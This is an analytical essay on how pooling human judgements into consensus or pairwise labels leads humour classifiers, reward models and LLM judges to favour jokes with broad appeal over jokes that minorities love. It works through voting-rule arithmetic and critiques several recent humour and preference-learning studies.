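People beat GPT-4 by ten points when the crowd's favourites count as the right answers, but GPT-4 beats people by almost four when the editors' favourites are used instead. T5 matched the editors as often as the three people did, although it had no information about the cartoons. It could not have judged how well a caption fitted its cartoon, so it must have learned something about the wording that editors favour, such as length or style.

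The 19-point gap in the people's scores doesn't directly measure how far editors and readers disagree. The crowd's favourites may have stood out more clearly from the captions paired with them, which would make those questions easier. The scores also come from a small sample of three people with ties to the project. But the reversal between people and models still shows that the choice of labels can decide which appear to have the better sense of humour. Hessel and colleagues warn against treating the editors' selections as the truth about what is funny.

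Editors' taste may also be easier to put into words than a crowd's. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements from seven fields, including humour, fiction and mathematics. They compared models that used written criteria with models trained directly on the texts and people's preferences. Across the fields, written criteria accounted for experts' selections best and community votes worst, and they tended to miss more as the number of judges grew. Humour was easier to describe than some of the other fields, so the difference between experts and crowds may be smaller for jokes. If the difference does hold for jokes, a prompt that describes an editor's taste will guide an LLM judge better than one that describes a crowd's.

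## Why does pooling judgements favour jokes with broad appeal?

When groups of raters love different jokes, a pooled ranking may put a joke first that nobody loves. Suppose three equal groups of raters compare four new jokes. One group loves joke A, a pun, another loves B, an absurd joke, and the third loves D, a dark joke. Everyone ranks joke C, a mild remark about airports, second and is indifferent between the other two.

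When raters compare C with A, A's fans choose A and everyone else chooses C, so C wins two thirds of the time. C also wins two thirds of the time against B and D. When raters compare A with B, A's fans choose A, B's fans choose B, and D's fans call it a tie, so the result is even. The table counts a tie as half a win.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
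| A | – | 50% | 33% | 50% | 44% |
| B | 50% | – | 33% | 50% | 44% |
| C | 67% | 67% | – | 67% | 67% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 33% | – | 44% |

C comes first although it is nobody's favourite. Yes-or-no labels can have the same effect. If people say yes to their first and second choices, everyone says yes to C and 33% say yes to each of the other jokes, so a majority vote labels only C funny. If people say yes only to their favourite, C gets no yeses and the others still get 33% each, so a majority vote rejects all four jokes.

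### Three tastes or one?

A Bradley-Terry model fits these results exactly. If C has a strength of 2 and the other jokes each have a strength of 1, the model predicts that C beats A in 2/(2 + 1) of comparisons, or 67%, and that A beats B in 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

Differences in taste can also produce results that no set of strengths could match, as in the earlier example where X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, studied how such cycles affect a model that gives each item a single score. One of their datasets was Jester, a collection of joke ratings, which they converted into pairwise preferences. As they let the model distinguish the jokes more finely, it lost less information about them, but there was more error from preferences that no single score could fit. So a bad fit can be a sign that tastes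 differ, though they may differ even when the fit is perfect.

At least two other rater pools would produce the same table. In one, everybody has the same mild preference for C but answers inconsistently, picking C over any other joke two thirds of the time and picking at random between any two of A, B and D. In the other, a third of raters always prefer C, while the rest see no difference between the jokes and pick at random.

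In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous comparisons without a tie option can't distinguish such pools, however many answers researchers collect. The answers show the average preference for each pair, but researchers can't tell from them how much of the disagreement is stable or how many people had no preference. When C beats A 67% of the time, stable differences in taste could account for all of the variance in the answers or none of it.

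Asking each rater the same question twice tells the first two pools apart. In both, two different raters disagree about C and A 44% of the time. In the pool with three tastes, nobody changes her answer the second time, but in the pool with one inconsistent taste, 44% do. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these two kinds of disagreement measures how much of the disagreement between raters is stable, and that letting raters choose a tie shows how many have no preference. They tested their method only on simulated data, and it assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on her first, which may not be true if she remembers it.

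Recording who gave each answer would also help, even if nobody judged the same pair twice. In the pool with three tastes, everyone who chooses A over C also chooses C over B. If everyone shared one inconsistent taste, only two thirds of those who chose A over C would also choose C over B.

C is the best choice for each person if everyone mildly prefers it, but if there are three tastes, each person would have preferred some other joke.

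### How much people enjoy the jokes

Suppose each person gets 10 points of enjoyment from their favourite joke, fewer from C and none from the other two. The table shows the average enjoyment for two possible scores for C.

| What people hear | If C is worth 4 | If C is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears C | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Everyone hears A | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Each person hears their favourite | 10.00 | 10.00 |

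If C is worth 4, it is the best single joke. If it is worth 3, A gives more enjoyment on average, but every comparison comes out the same and C still ranks first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always recover the order of average enjoyment from anonymous comparisons alone. The two columns show why, since they produce identical data but have different best single jokes.

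This example assumes that people always choose the joke they enjoy more. Real raters sometimes choose the one they enjoy less, and how often they do so gives some information about the strength of their preference. A rater who enjoys one joke far more than another will nearly always choose it, while a rater with a slight preference will often choose the other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, represent this with a separate Bradley-Terry model for each person, based on that person's own enjoyment.

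Suppose a rater who gets 10 from one joke and 0 from another still picks the second 1% of the time. C then wins 55% of its comparisons if it is worth 3, but only 48% if it is worth 2. It loses first place once its value falls below about 2.2. So inconsistent answers help, but when C is worth between 2.2 and 3.33, it still ranks above A even though A gives more enjoyment on average.

Gölz and colleagues also calculate the worst case for choosing a single joke. At this level of inconsistency, if each rater gives one comparison, any rule will sometimes choose a joke when another would give about 2.3 times as much enjoyment. For a Bradley-Terry ranking, this ratio can be higher, but it is at most 5.5 if researchers draw the two jokes in each pair independently.

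Pairwise comparisons can fail to identify the best joke when only a minority enjoys it, even if they enjoy it intensely. Suppose 19% of people get 10 points from one joke and nothing from any other, while the remaining 81% get nothing from that joke and 1 point from each of the others. With the same 1% inconsistency, every comparison comes out almost exactly even, because the minority chooses its joke nearly every time and the majority rejects it only 61% of the time. The minority's joke averages 1.9 points and each of the others 0.8, but one comparison per person doesn't reveal which joke has the higher average.

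### Ranking by average win rate

C's success illustrates a general result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people with different preferences supply the comparisons, Bradley-Terry training ranks the items by Borda count. A joke's Borda count is its average win rate against the other jokes. They were studying chatbots that learn from human preferences, but the same mathematics applies to jokes.

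Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. They draw both items in each pair independently from the same distribution. Let q_j be the chance of drawing joke j, and let s_j be its fitted strength. A joke with strength t should then have an average win rate of

f(t) = Σ_j [q_j × t / (t + s_j)].

This sum includes the chance of drawing the same joke twice, which counts as a tie.

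Training adjusts the strengths until no small change improves the fit. At that point, each joke's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, as in the earlier example with X, Y and Z. A joke with strength s_i therefore has a Borda count of f(s_i). The function f is the same for every joke and always rises with t, so one joke has a higher strength than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

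In the three-taste example, f(2) is 62.5% and f(1) is 45.8%. These values differ slightly from the averages in the table because they include each joke's tie with itself.

The proof requires enough answers for the observed win rates to match those of the whole population. If a joke never loses, the proof also requires a small penalty on extreme scores to keep that joke's strength finite.

The choice of pairs also matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair is equally likely. Halpern and colleagues allow some jokes to appear more often than others, so a win against a joke that appears often counts for more. Both versions require the two jokes in a pair to be drawn independently. #HashtagWars doesn't meet that condition because it has no pairs in which both tweets are from outside the top ten.

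Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the theorem to such data. They also warn that the ranking may become much worse, with no limit on how much enjoyment could be lost. They are concerned about Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous language models, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Finally, the model must be free to give each joke any score. A model that calculates scores from a fixed list of features, such as a clear punchline or dark humour, can't do this, because changing the weight of one feature changes the score of every joke that has it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the score is a weighted sum of features, training can rank one item above another even when everyone prefers the second, which the Borda count never does. The theorem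 is therefore a good guide to rankings of a fixed set of jokes, but only an approximate one to models that score new jokes.

Researchers may choose a voting rule without realising it. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on preferences can amount to a Borda count even when the designers meant to stay neutral about whose preferences should prevail.

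### When the majority's favourite loses

Such a ranking does not always follow the majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and the other three prefer blue to red and red to green.

If everyone compares every pair, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two. Red has the highest Borda count, although three of the five people rank blue first. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, but only 40% of people prefer red to blue.

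Blue loses because two people put it last and nobody puts red last. Green is nobody's favourite, but without it, blue would beat red by three votes to two. The ranking of two good jokes can similarly depend on which weaker jokes the researchers happened to include.

The ranking also depends on how often raters see each pair. If they compare red with blue more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the Bradley-Terry model ranks blue first, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Halpern and colleagues say that researchers commonly replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This also puts blue first, because blue then beats both other colours, while red beats only green.

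Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider it a fault that red wins, and argue that a system should return blue. Taking into account how much each person enjoys red and blue can strengthen their case. Suppose blue's three fans get 10 units of enjoyment from blue and 3 from red, while the other two people get 5 from red and none from blue. Blue then averages 6.0 and red 3.8. Red still wins the Borda count, even though most people prefer blue and average enjoyment is higher with blue.

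Blue's fans could also make blue win by lying. If they claimed to prefer green to red, blue would keep its six wins, green would have five and red four. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences. The incentive seems unlikely to matter much for paid raters with no stake in the result, but it could matter in a contest where voters have friends among the entrants.

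In the three-taste example, A overtakes C only if more than 60% of raters love A. Each fan of A gives it three wins, one more than C gets. Every other rater gives C two wins and A only half a win, from a tie, so C gets 1.5 more than A. If 55% of raters love A and the rest split evenly between B and D, C still comes first, even though A would average 5.5 points of enjoyment and C only 3 or 4.

The same arithmetic explains why strong feelings count for so little. Each rater's contribution to a joke's Borda count depends only on where she ranks the joke. If she moves A from second place to first, above C, A gains the same amount whether she enjoys it slightly more than C or ten times as much. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability over deep support. "Majority-preference bias" is a reasonable name for the usual result, but the bias can also put the joke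 that a majority likes best at a disadvantage.

### Outvoted, passed over or never asked

A joke can score low even though some people love it, or high even though some people hate it. This can happen for several reasons, which need different corrections.

A minority can be outvoted even when there are only two options. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people value one response at 1 and another at 0.5. The other 10% find the first response offensive and value it at −10, but also value the second at 0.5. The first response has the lower average value, −0.1 against 0.5. But it wins 56% of comparisons, because the majority chooses it a little more often than not and the minority is too small to change the result. A joke that mildly amuses most people at the expense of a small group could win in the same way.

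In the three-taste example, C wins because it is an acceptable compromise for all three groups, not because a majority outvotes the others. The groups are the same size, and A, B and D would tie if raters judged only those three jokes. In the colour example, red is the compromise, and the majority loses out.

The raters may also differ from the audience. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grants.

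A skewed pool of raters can either help or hurt a polarising joke. Suppose the three groups are equally common in the audience, but 70% of the raters come from the group that loves A and 15% from each of the others. A then has an average win rate of 75% and C has 67%, so A comes first, although two thirds of the audience gets nothing from it.

Recruiting raters who match the audience would correct the last ranking and return C to first place. It wouldn't help the 10% who find a joke offensive, because they would still be only 10% of the raters. An aggregation rule that follows the majority in each pair could make blue win, but it would also choose C, which beats every other joke in a direct vote.

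### When one joke has to please everyone

Broad appeal is often the right target if everyone has to hear the same joke, as at the start of a wedding speech. A makes a third of the guests laugh hard and leaves the rest silent, while C makes everyone smile. If C is worth 4, it also gives the highest average enjoyment. Even if it is worth 3, a speaker could reasonably choose it so that nobody feels left out.

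Halpern and colleagues support this view with a simple example. One option is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies the values together ranks the first higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. By that rule, C beats A even if people enjoy C only slightly, because A is worth nothing to two thirds of them and its product is therefore zero.

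Giving strong preferences more weight can mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. For example, some people may love a joke because it is cruel to others in the room.

Pooled comparisons can even rank jokes correctly by average enjoyment. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens when people's departures from a joke's average follow the same distribution for every joke and are independent from one joke to the next. Roughly, the jokes must be equally divisive. C and A break this condition because everyone enjoys C equally, while A gives some people 10 and others nothing. HaHackathon's measure of disagreement is too noisy to show how badly real jokes break it.

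The argument for C fails if different people can hear different jokes. A chatbot usually talks to one person at a time, so nobody else has to enjoy the joke it tells. In the three-taste example, telling each person their favourite joke scores 10 points on average, compared with 4 for C. The gain would be smaller in practice, because real tastes are less clear-cut and a system would have to learn each person's taste from noisy answers.

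A collection of jokes doesn't need a compromise either. An editor who picks the top three jokes from the pooled ranking would print C and two of A, B and D. If each reader's enjoyment depends on the best joke on the page and C is worth 4, the average is 8, because C is the best joke on the page for one group. Printing A, B and D would give every reader a favourite and raise the average to 10.

Even when everyone has to hear the same joke, C should be reasonably funny, and its win rate can't show whether it is. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. Researchers could check whether C is bland by also asking raters how funny they find it on its own.

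## What does a model trained on these labels reward?

A model trained on consensus labels can only learn which kinds of jokes tend to get which label. It can't learn how many raters liked a joke or how much they enjoyed it, because the labels don't record either.

### HUMORCHAIN's discriminator

Zhang and colleagues used their own system to write several captions for each image, and their raters judged a random sample of them. They used 5,054 of the 5,320 labelled image-caption pairs for training and 266 for testing. Because one system wrote all the captions, the model couldn't succeed by recognising a caption's source. Early joke detectors could do this when their non-jokes were news headlines.

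The team started with Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a 2025 model with four billion parameters that takes both images and text. They adapted it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The first version could output only yes or no. The team then added a small network that turns the model's internal representation of a caption into a probability, which let them set the acceptance threshold of 0.66.

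| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled humorous | 65 | 55 | 120 |
| Labelled not humorous | 32 | 114 | 146 |
| Total | 97 | 169 | 266 |

Of the 97 captions the model accepts, 65 are labelled "humorous", a precision of 67%. It accepts 65 of the 120 captions with that label, a recall of 54%. The model agrees with the consensus label 67% of the time, and a rule that rejected every caption would agree 55% of the time.

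Zhang and colleagues chose 0.66 to balance precision against the number of extra captions the system has to write. The discriminator accepts 36.5% of captions, so the system writes an average of 2.74 for each one accepted. This trade-off treats a rejected caption only as another caption to write, so the system isn't penalised for rejecting one that some people would have loved.

The 67% is a rough figure because it rests on 97 accepted captions, which gives it a standard error of about five points. The team had no separate test set, so if they chose 0.66 by looking at these 266 captions, the result is slightly inflated. The model's precision was 52.3% before training and 63.6% in its yes-or-no version, so training clearly helped, but the last 3.4 points could be chance. Zhang and colleagues also report that the discriminator raises the proportion of humorous captions from 45% to 67%. Both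 percentages come from the same 266 captions (120 of 266 and 65 of 97), not from the running system's output. Still, people preferred the full system's captions to unfiltered ones in about three out of four comparisons.

General-purpose language models given only a prompt behave very differently on the same 266 captions. Claude 3.5 Haiku is from 2024, and the other two models are from 2025.

| Model | Share of humorous captions accepted | Share of other captions accepted |
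|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 84% |
| Trained discriminator | 54% | 22% |

The prompted models accept almost everything, so they would accept a minority's favourite caption, but also nearly any caption that nobody likes. Training on the labels teaches a model to reject captions, so it matters which ones it rejects.

### The 55 rejected captions

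Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that their system "remains biased toward captions that appeal to the majority", but they don't test this. They don't report how many raters liked each of the 55 humorous captions that the discriminator rejected, so we can't tell whether those captions divided raters. Some may be captions that two raters loved. Others may be weak captions that got two yeses by luck, or popular ones that the model misclassified.

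It is possible to calculate what a perfect discriminator would do. A classifier trained to minimise the usual error measure, cross-entropy, does best if its output equals the probability that a caption gets the label. If a share p of the rater population would say yes to a caption, the probability of at least two yeses from five raters is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴.

This reaches 0.66 when p is about 40%. A perfect discriminator would therefore accept every caption that at least 40% of people like and reject the rest, however much their fans love them.

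The bar of 0.66 is stricter than the panel whose labels the discriminator learned from. A caption that 30% of people like gets past a panel of five 47% of the time, but a perfect discriminator would estimate its chances at 0.47 and reject it every time. The bar therefore undoes part of the leniency of the two-of-five rule. With a bar of 0.5, a caption would pass if at least 31% of people liked it. For captions that only 20% of people like to pass, the bar would have to be 0.26.

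The real discriminator is far from perfect, and its mistakes needn't all hurt minority favourites. It can't observe p, so it judges a new caption by how raters labelled similar captions in training. Suppose raters labelled 20 of 100 absurd captions humorous and the model can't tell the good ones from the bad. It will give them all a probability of about 0.2, including one that 60% of people would enjoy. It may also accept a caption with few fans because it resembles popular ones. Calculation alone can't show which kind of mistake is more common.

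### Learning a crowd's ranking

Training works better with more consistent labels. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) split 379 of *The New Yorker*'s caption contests into 279 for training and 100 for testing. For each cartoon, they paired captions that readers had ranked in the top ten with captions ranked 1000 to 1009. They also made harder pairs from ranks 30 to 39 and 300 to 309. They then trained GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the 5,580 training pairs, along with a written description of each cartoon and an explanation of each joke by o1-preview, another 2024 model.

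| Who chose | Ranks 1–10 against 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average of five caption experts | 78% | 61.6% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The best expert was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest. The experts judged fewer pairs than the models did and saw the actual cartoons, so the comparison is approximate.

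The improvement from 67.3% to 82.4% probably overstates the effect of training. On a subset of 200 test pairs, Zhou and colleagues got 73.5% from GPT-4o without a persona and 76.5% when they told it to judge as a female lawyer. Compared with 76.5%, fine-tuning adds six points rather than 15. None of the nine personas raised GPT-4o's accuracy by more than three points, which is about one standard error on 200 pairs. Training on thousands of readers' preferences still helped much more than describing a typical reader in a prompt.

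The model learned the crowd's ranking, including its treatment of divisive captions. If the three points on the readers' scale count as 1, 2 and 3, a caption that 10% of readers find funny and the rest find unfunny averages 1.2, the same as one that 20% find somewhat funny and the rest find unfunny. Both would rank very low, and a model that reproduced the ranking perfectly would rank them equally low. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their data reflect the tastes of one audience.

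Improving prediction conflicts with reducing bias in a model of pooled preferences. The more accurately the model predicts the pooled result, the more closely it reproduces the effect of pooling on jokes with few fans.

The card game *Cards Against Humanity* shows how strong this pull can be. Players complete a prompt card with a punchline card, often an offensive one. In the online version, one player sees a prompt and ten punchlines and picks the funniest. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of these games from November 2023 to April 2025. A rule that ignores the prompt and always picks whichever of the ten punchlines players chose most often in other rounds matches the player's choice 19.1% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

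Fettach and colleagues also trained a model on people's choices in 84,110 rounds. It received numerical representations of the text on both cards, along with the punchline's topics, so it could in principle learn which punchlines suit which prompts. It scored 19.8%, less than a percentage point higher than using popularity alone.

That makes sense if players' tastes differ and the model has no information about the player. Suppose 19% of players would pick card A from a certain hand and 9% would pick each of the other nine. The best guess for an unknown player is always A, although it is wrong for 81% of players. Naming any other card lowers the model's expected accuracy. Training doesn't reward the model for learning that a ninth of those other players would have picked card F, because its input doesn't identify them.

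### Features and shortcuts

Most trained models give a score without showing what it is based on. Tikhonov and Ivanov's preference model is easier to inspect because it uses named features. Clear punchlines and subverted expectations were useful features in all three datasets. A joke without a clear punchline therefore tends to score lower, even if the people who enjoy that kind of joke do so because it lacks one.

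Another of the 17 features, "Universality", rewards widely understood references. If its weight is positive, the model directly penalises jokes like the oogiri answer about recruiting heroes, which depends on knowing a convention of fantasy stories. Tikhonov and Ivanov don't give the weights in their paper, so the feature may have little influence or none.

The feature scores also don't reliably measure the features they are named after. In the team's example, the language model gave the joke about garages charging for air 1.0 for character-driven humour, though it has no characters. The model gave the same joke 0.0 for subverting expectations, though the punchline depends on a second meaning of "inflation".

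Spangher and colleagues looked for what predicts upvotes on Reddit's jokes forum. They had language models propose criteria, scored the jokes on each one, and compared the results with a model trained directly on the jokes (a 2024 version of Llama 3.1). The strongest criterion was how likely a joke is to be shared. Its AUC was 0.613, which means it ranks a random successful joke above a random unsuccessful one 61% of the time. Misdirection came next, with an AUC of 0.607.

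All the written criteria together account for about 85% of the signal, meaning that their improvement over guessing is about 85% as large as the directly trained model's. This figure is not the share of people's preferences that the criteria explain. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, so if the trained model had an AUC of 0.70 and the criteria 0.67 (invented figures), the share would be 0.17/0.20, or 85%, although both would still get many pairs wrong.

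Shareability is close to a definition of broad appeal, so its place at the top fits the idea that such models reward broad appeal. But the finding is partly circular, because upvotes count how many people liked a joke enough to vote for it, and jokes that people want to pass on are likely to get more of them. The study also can't show what happens to minority tastes, because its model of preference has a term for shared taste but leaves personal taste in the remainder with noise.

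A trained model can also learn cues that have nothing to do with humour. To check that they could detect such cues, Spangher and colleagues planted one, adding a footnote mark to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the unsuccessful ones. With equal numbers of each, a model using only the mark would be right 70% of the time, more often than the best real criterion. Their checks found the planted cues every time. Natural cues were common too. When the team corrected for 70 of them in a set of short stories from Reddit, the trained model's AUC fell from 0.79 to about 0.74.

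In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the most obvious cues from their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts by language models, in eight genres. They discarded texts with bad grammar, factual errors or clear departures from the instructions, and excluded pairs with large differences in length. Three trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of the three agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point, so a pair could count even if the third annotator loved the losing text.

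Reward models can score 95% on a standard test that emphasises safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. On the new pairs, four reward models that output a single number averaged 52.7%, and fourteen prompted LLM judges, released in 2025 or shortly before, averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches models to detect objective errors.

One of the eight genres is called "Funny", and covers things like comic fan fiction and internet slang as well as jokes.

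| Models | "Funny", English | "Funny", Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four reward models with a single number (average) | 57% | 49% |
| Fourteen prompted judges (average) | 49% | 45% |
| Best prompted judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 56.9% |
| Best reward model that reasons first, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 67.9% |

The last row is an exception. Its model reached 81.8% in English across all genres, and Ying and colleagues present that score as the result for reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. But the three such models they tested averaged about 65% across both languages.

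There are other reasons to treat the 52.7% with care. One of the four reward models was built to grade mathematics. Another, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which is far above chance for a sample that size. Two of the four have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

Length wasn't fully controlled either. In English, the standard deviation of length is 1,802 for the preferred texts and 593 for the rejected ones. These figures would be nearly the same if the two texts in each pair were close in length. The benchmark is good evidence that general reward models are bad at judging creative writing, but it doesn't show which way they err or whether training on judgements of humour would improve them.

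### Scores for answers that divide people

Researchers need to know which texts are divisive before they can test how a model treats them, and three or five raters per text are too few to show this. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 judgements for each item. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, covers open-ended requests to chatbots, such as "Write a metaphor about time", rather than jokes in particular. People rated 15 responses to each of 50 requests from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings, and compared ten pairs of responses per request, giving another 12,500 judgements.

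Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human rating with three kinds of model score: the probability that a language model assigns to the response, the output of six leading reward models, and the ratings of four LLM judges, including GPT-4o. All three kinds tracked the human averages less well for responses on which people disagreed, and also for responses of similar quality.

At first sight this is just what majority-preference bias would look like, but there is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. A response can average 4.8 only if nearly everybody gives it a 5, so responses that divide people have averages nearer the middle of the scale. That leaves less variation for a model's scores to track. If the correlation is r for all responses, and the averages in a subset vary only u times as much, the correlation in the subset should be

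ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r at 0.5 and half the usual variation, this gives 0.28. The correlation would fall by almost half even if the model were no worse at judging divisive responses. The same problem affects the pairs. When people split almost evenly, the two responses' human scores are nearly equal, so there is little difference to predict.

The subsets are also small. For the ratings, Jiang and colleagues took the 2% to 16% of responses with the most disagreement, or between 15 and 120 responses. A correlation based on 15 responses has a standard error of almost 0.3.

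Their measure of disagreement also misses polarising responses. They used Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of people who gave rating i. Entropy is highest, at 2.32, when ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5. If 30% of people give a response 5 and the rest give it 1, its entropy is only 0.88. A response that everyone rates 2, 3 or 4, in equal numbers, has an entropy of 1.58 and would count as more divisive. The subset with the most disagreement is therefore likely to contain responses that got every possible rating, and few that a minority loved and everyone else disliked.

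With 25 ratings per response, researchers could run a better test. They could pair responses that have the same average rating, one with ratings close to the average and one with ratings at both ends of the scale, and check whether reward models score the second response lower. Matching on the average would also remove the problem with the correlations.

### Models with a taste of their own

Prompted LLM judges aren't trained on these labels, so any bias they have must come from their general training. Fettach and colleagues gave 4,947 rounds of *Cards Against Humanity* to five models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model picked the funniest card in every round twice, with the cards in a different random order each time.

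The five models matched the player's choice between 13% and 18% of the time. Claude did best, and GPT and DeepSeek did worst. All of them beat random guessing, but none reached the 19.1% match rate of always picking the most popular card. Newer models may do better.

The models agreed much more with one another. Depending on the pair, two models picked the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list and Grok the last, but such habits can't explain the agreement. Fettach and colleagues compared choices that the models made from different shuffles, so two models that both favoured the third place would pick different cards.

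Shared preferences for certain topics are a better explanation. Four of the models chose cards involving bodily humour between 31% and 40% of the time, compared with 21% for players. GPT-5.2 was the exception, and picked fewer sexual cards than players did. All five picked cards about politics or identity less often than players. Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may steer models away from those topics.

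It is harder to say how bad 13% to 18% is, because only one player judged each round and the data don't show how often two players would agree. Two players with different tastes would match each other less often than either would match the most popular choice for that hand, so a second player might do no better than Claude. The comparison between models and people is also slightly unfair, since the models may agree with each other simply because each is more consistent than a group of strangers. The models repeated their choice 50% to 63% of the time when they saw the same cards in a new order.

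A study of oogiri, the Japanese game of witty answers, gives a clearer idea of how the models' taste differs. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected eight answers to each of 200 prompts. Three were by people, one with many votes on the original website, one with a middling number and one with few. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025, each wrote one answer that was meant to be funny. The last two were a serious answer by GPT-4.1 and a popular answer to a different prompt. Four Japanese speakers and the three models rated each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities.

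The models' funniness ratings correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.22 for GPT-4.1, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.27 for Claude. Noise in the human ratings can't be the main reason. Even if two raters' scores correlated at only 0.2, the average of four raters would have a reliability of 0.5, and a model that perfectly predicted what raters have in common would reach a correlation of 0.71 with that average.

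| Type of answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a person, many votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| By a person, few votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Answer to another prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Serious answer | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

All three models could tell a serious answer from a joke, but they hardly distinguished popular answers from unpopular ones. People rated the popular ones twice as high. Gemini even rated answers to the wrong prompt slightly above unpopular answers to the right one.

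People's funniness ratings were most closely related to what Sakabe and colleagues call empathy, meaning how easily the rater could relate to the answer. One prompt asked for a line to say while tearing up a coupon. A popular answer, "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'", scored 3.0 for empathy and 2.0 for funniness. GPT-4.1's answer, a line about the coupon now having zero calories, scored 1.25 and 0.75. The models' funniness ratings were most closely related to novelty. This helps explain why they gave high ratings to answers to the wrong prompt, which are unexpected.

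The link between empathy and funniness may be partly a halo effect, since the same people gave both ratings and may have rated an answer higher on everything because it made them laugh. If the link is real, it suggests that a model trained on pooled human ratings would have to give less weight to novelty and more to situations that raters recognise. An answer about a situation that only a few raters know would get a low average for both empathy and funniness, and the model would learn to score such answers low. Sakabe and colleagues didn't train a model on their ratings, so this is a prediction.

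### Bias or poor prediction?

A judge that tosses a coin has no majority-preference bias, because it is as likely to accept a joke that a few people love as one that everybody likes. Low accuracy on pooled labels may therefore be evidence against the bias rather than a mild form of it. The prompted judges that agreed with the annotators on 49% of English pairs and 45% of Chinese pairs in the "Funny" genre can't have been favouring what most annotators preferred. The same goes for the ratings of oogiri answers, where the models' main fault was that they rated nearly everything that looked like a joke highly. In the card game, the models' choices agree with one another more than with the players' favourites. That shared taste could hurt minority tastes too, but for a different reason, and retraining the models on players' choices would replace one bias with another.

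Majority-preference bias needs to be examined in the trained models themselves, but there is less evidence about them. The card game comes closest to showing the bias directly. A model trained on 84,110 real choices did hardly better than a rule based only on how many people like a card, so popularity was almost everything there was to learn from that data. Fine-tuning on *New Yorker* captions shows that a model can learn one crowd's ranking well, but Zhou and colleagues didn't check how it scores captions that divided the crowd. The Infinity-Chat results concern disagreement, but they measure how well models track the average, and the smaller variation among divisive responses could produce much of the effect.

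The evidence on HUMORCHAIN is the calculation above, which applies to a perfect discriminator, and Zhang and colleagues' statement about the real one. Five people judged each of the 120 humorous captions, so they could test the statement without new data by comparing how often the discriminator accepts captions with different numbers of yeses. If, for example, it accepted 65% of the captions with four or five yeses and 45% of those with two, with 60 captions in each group, the gap would be 2.2 times its standard error. Yeses alone can't separate a caption that two people love from one that two people mildly like, so a full test would also need ratings of how funny people found each caption.

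## What happens when jokes are generated to please the model?

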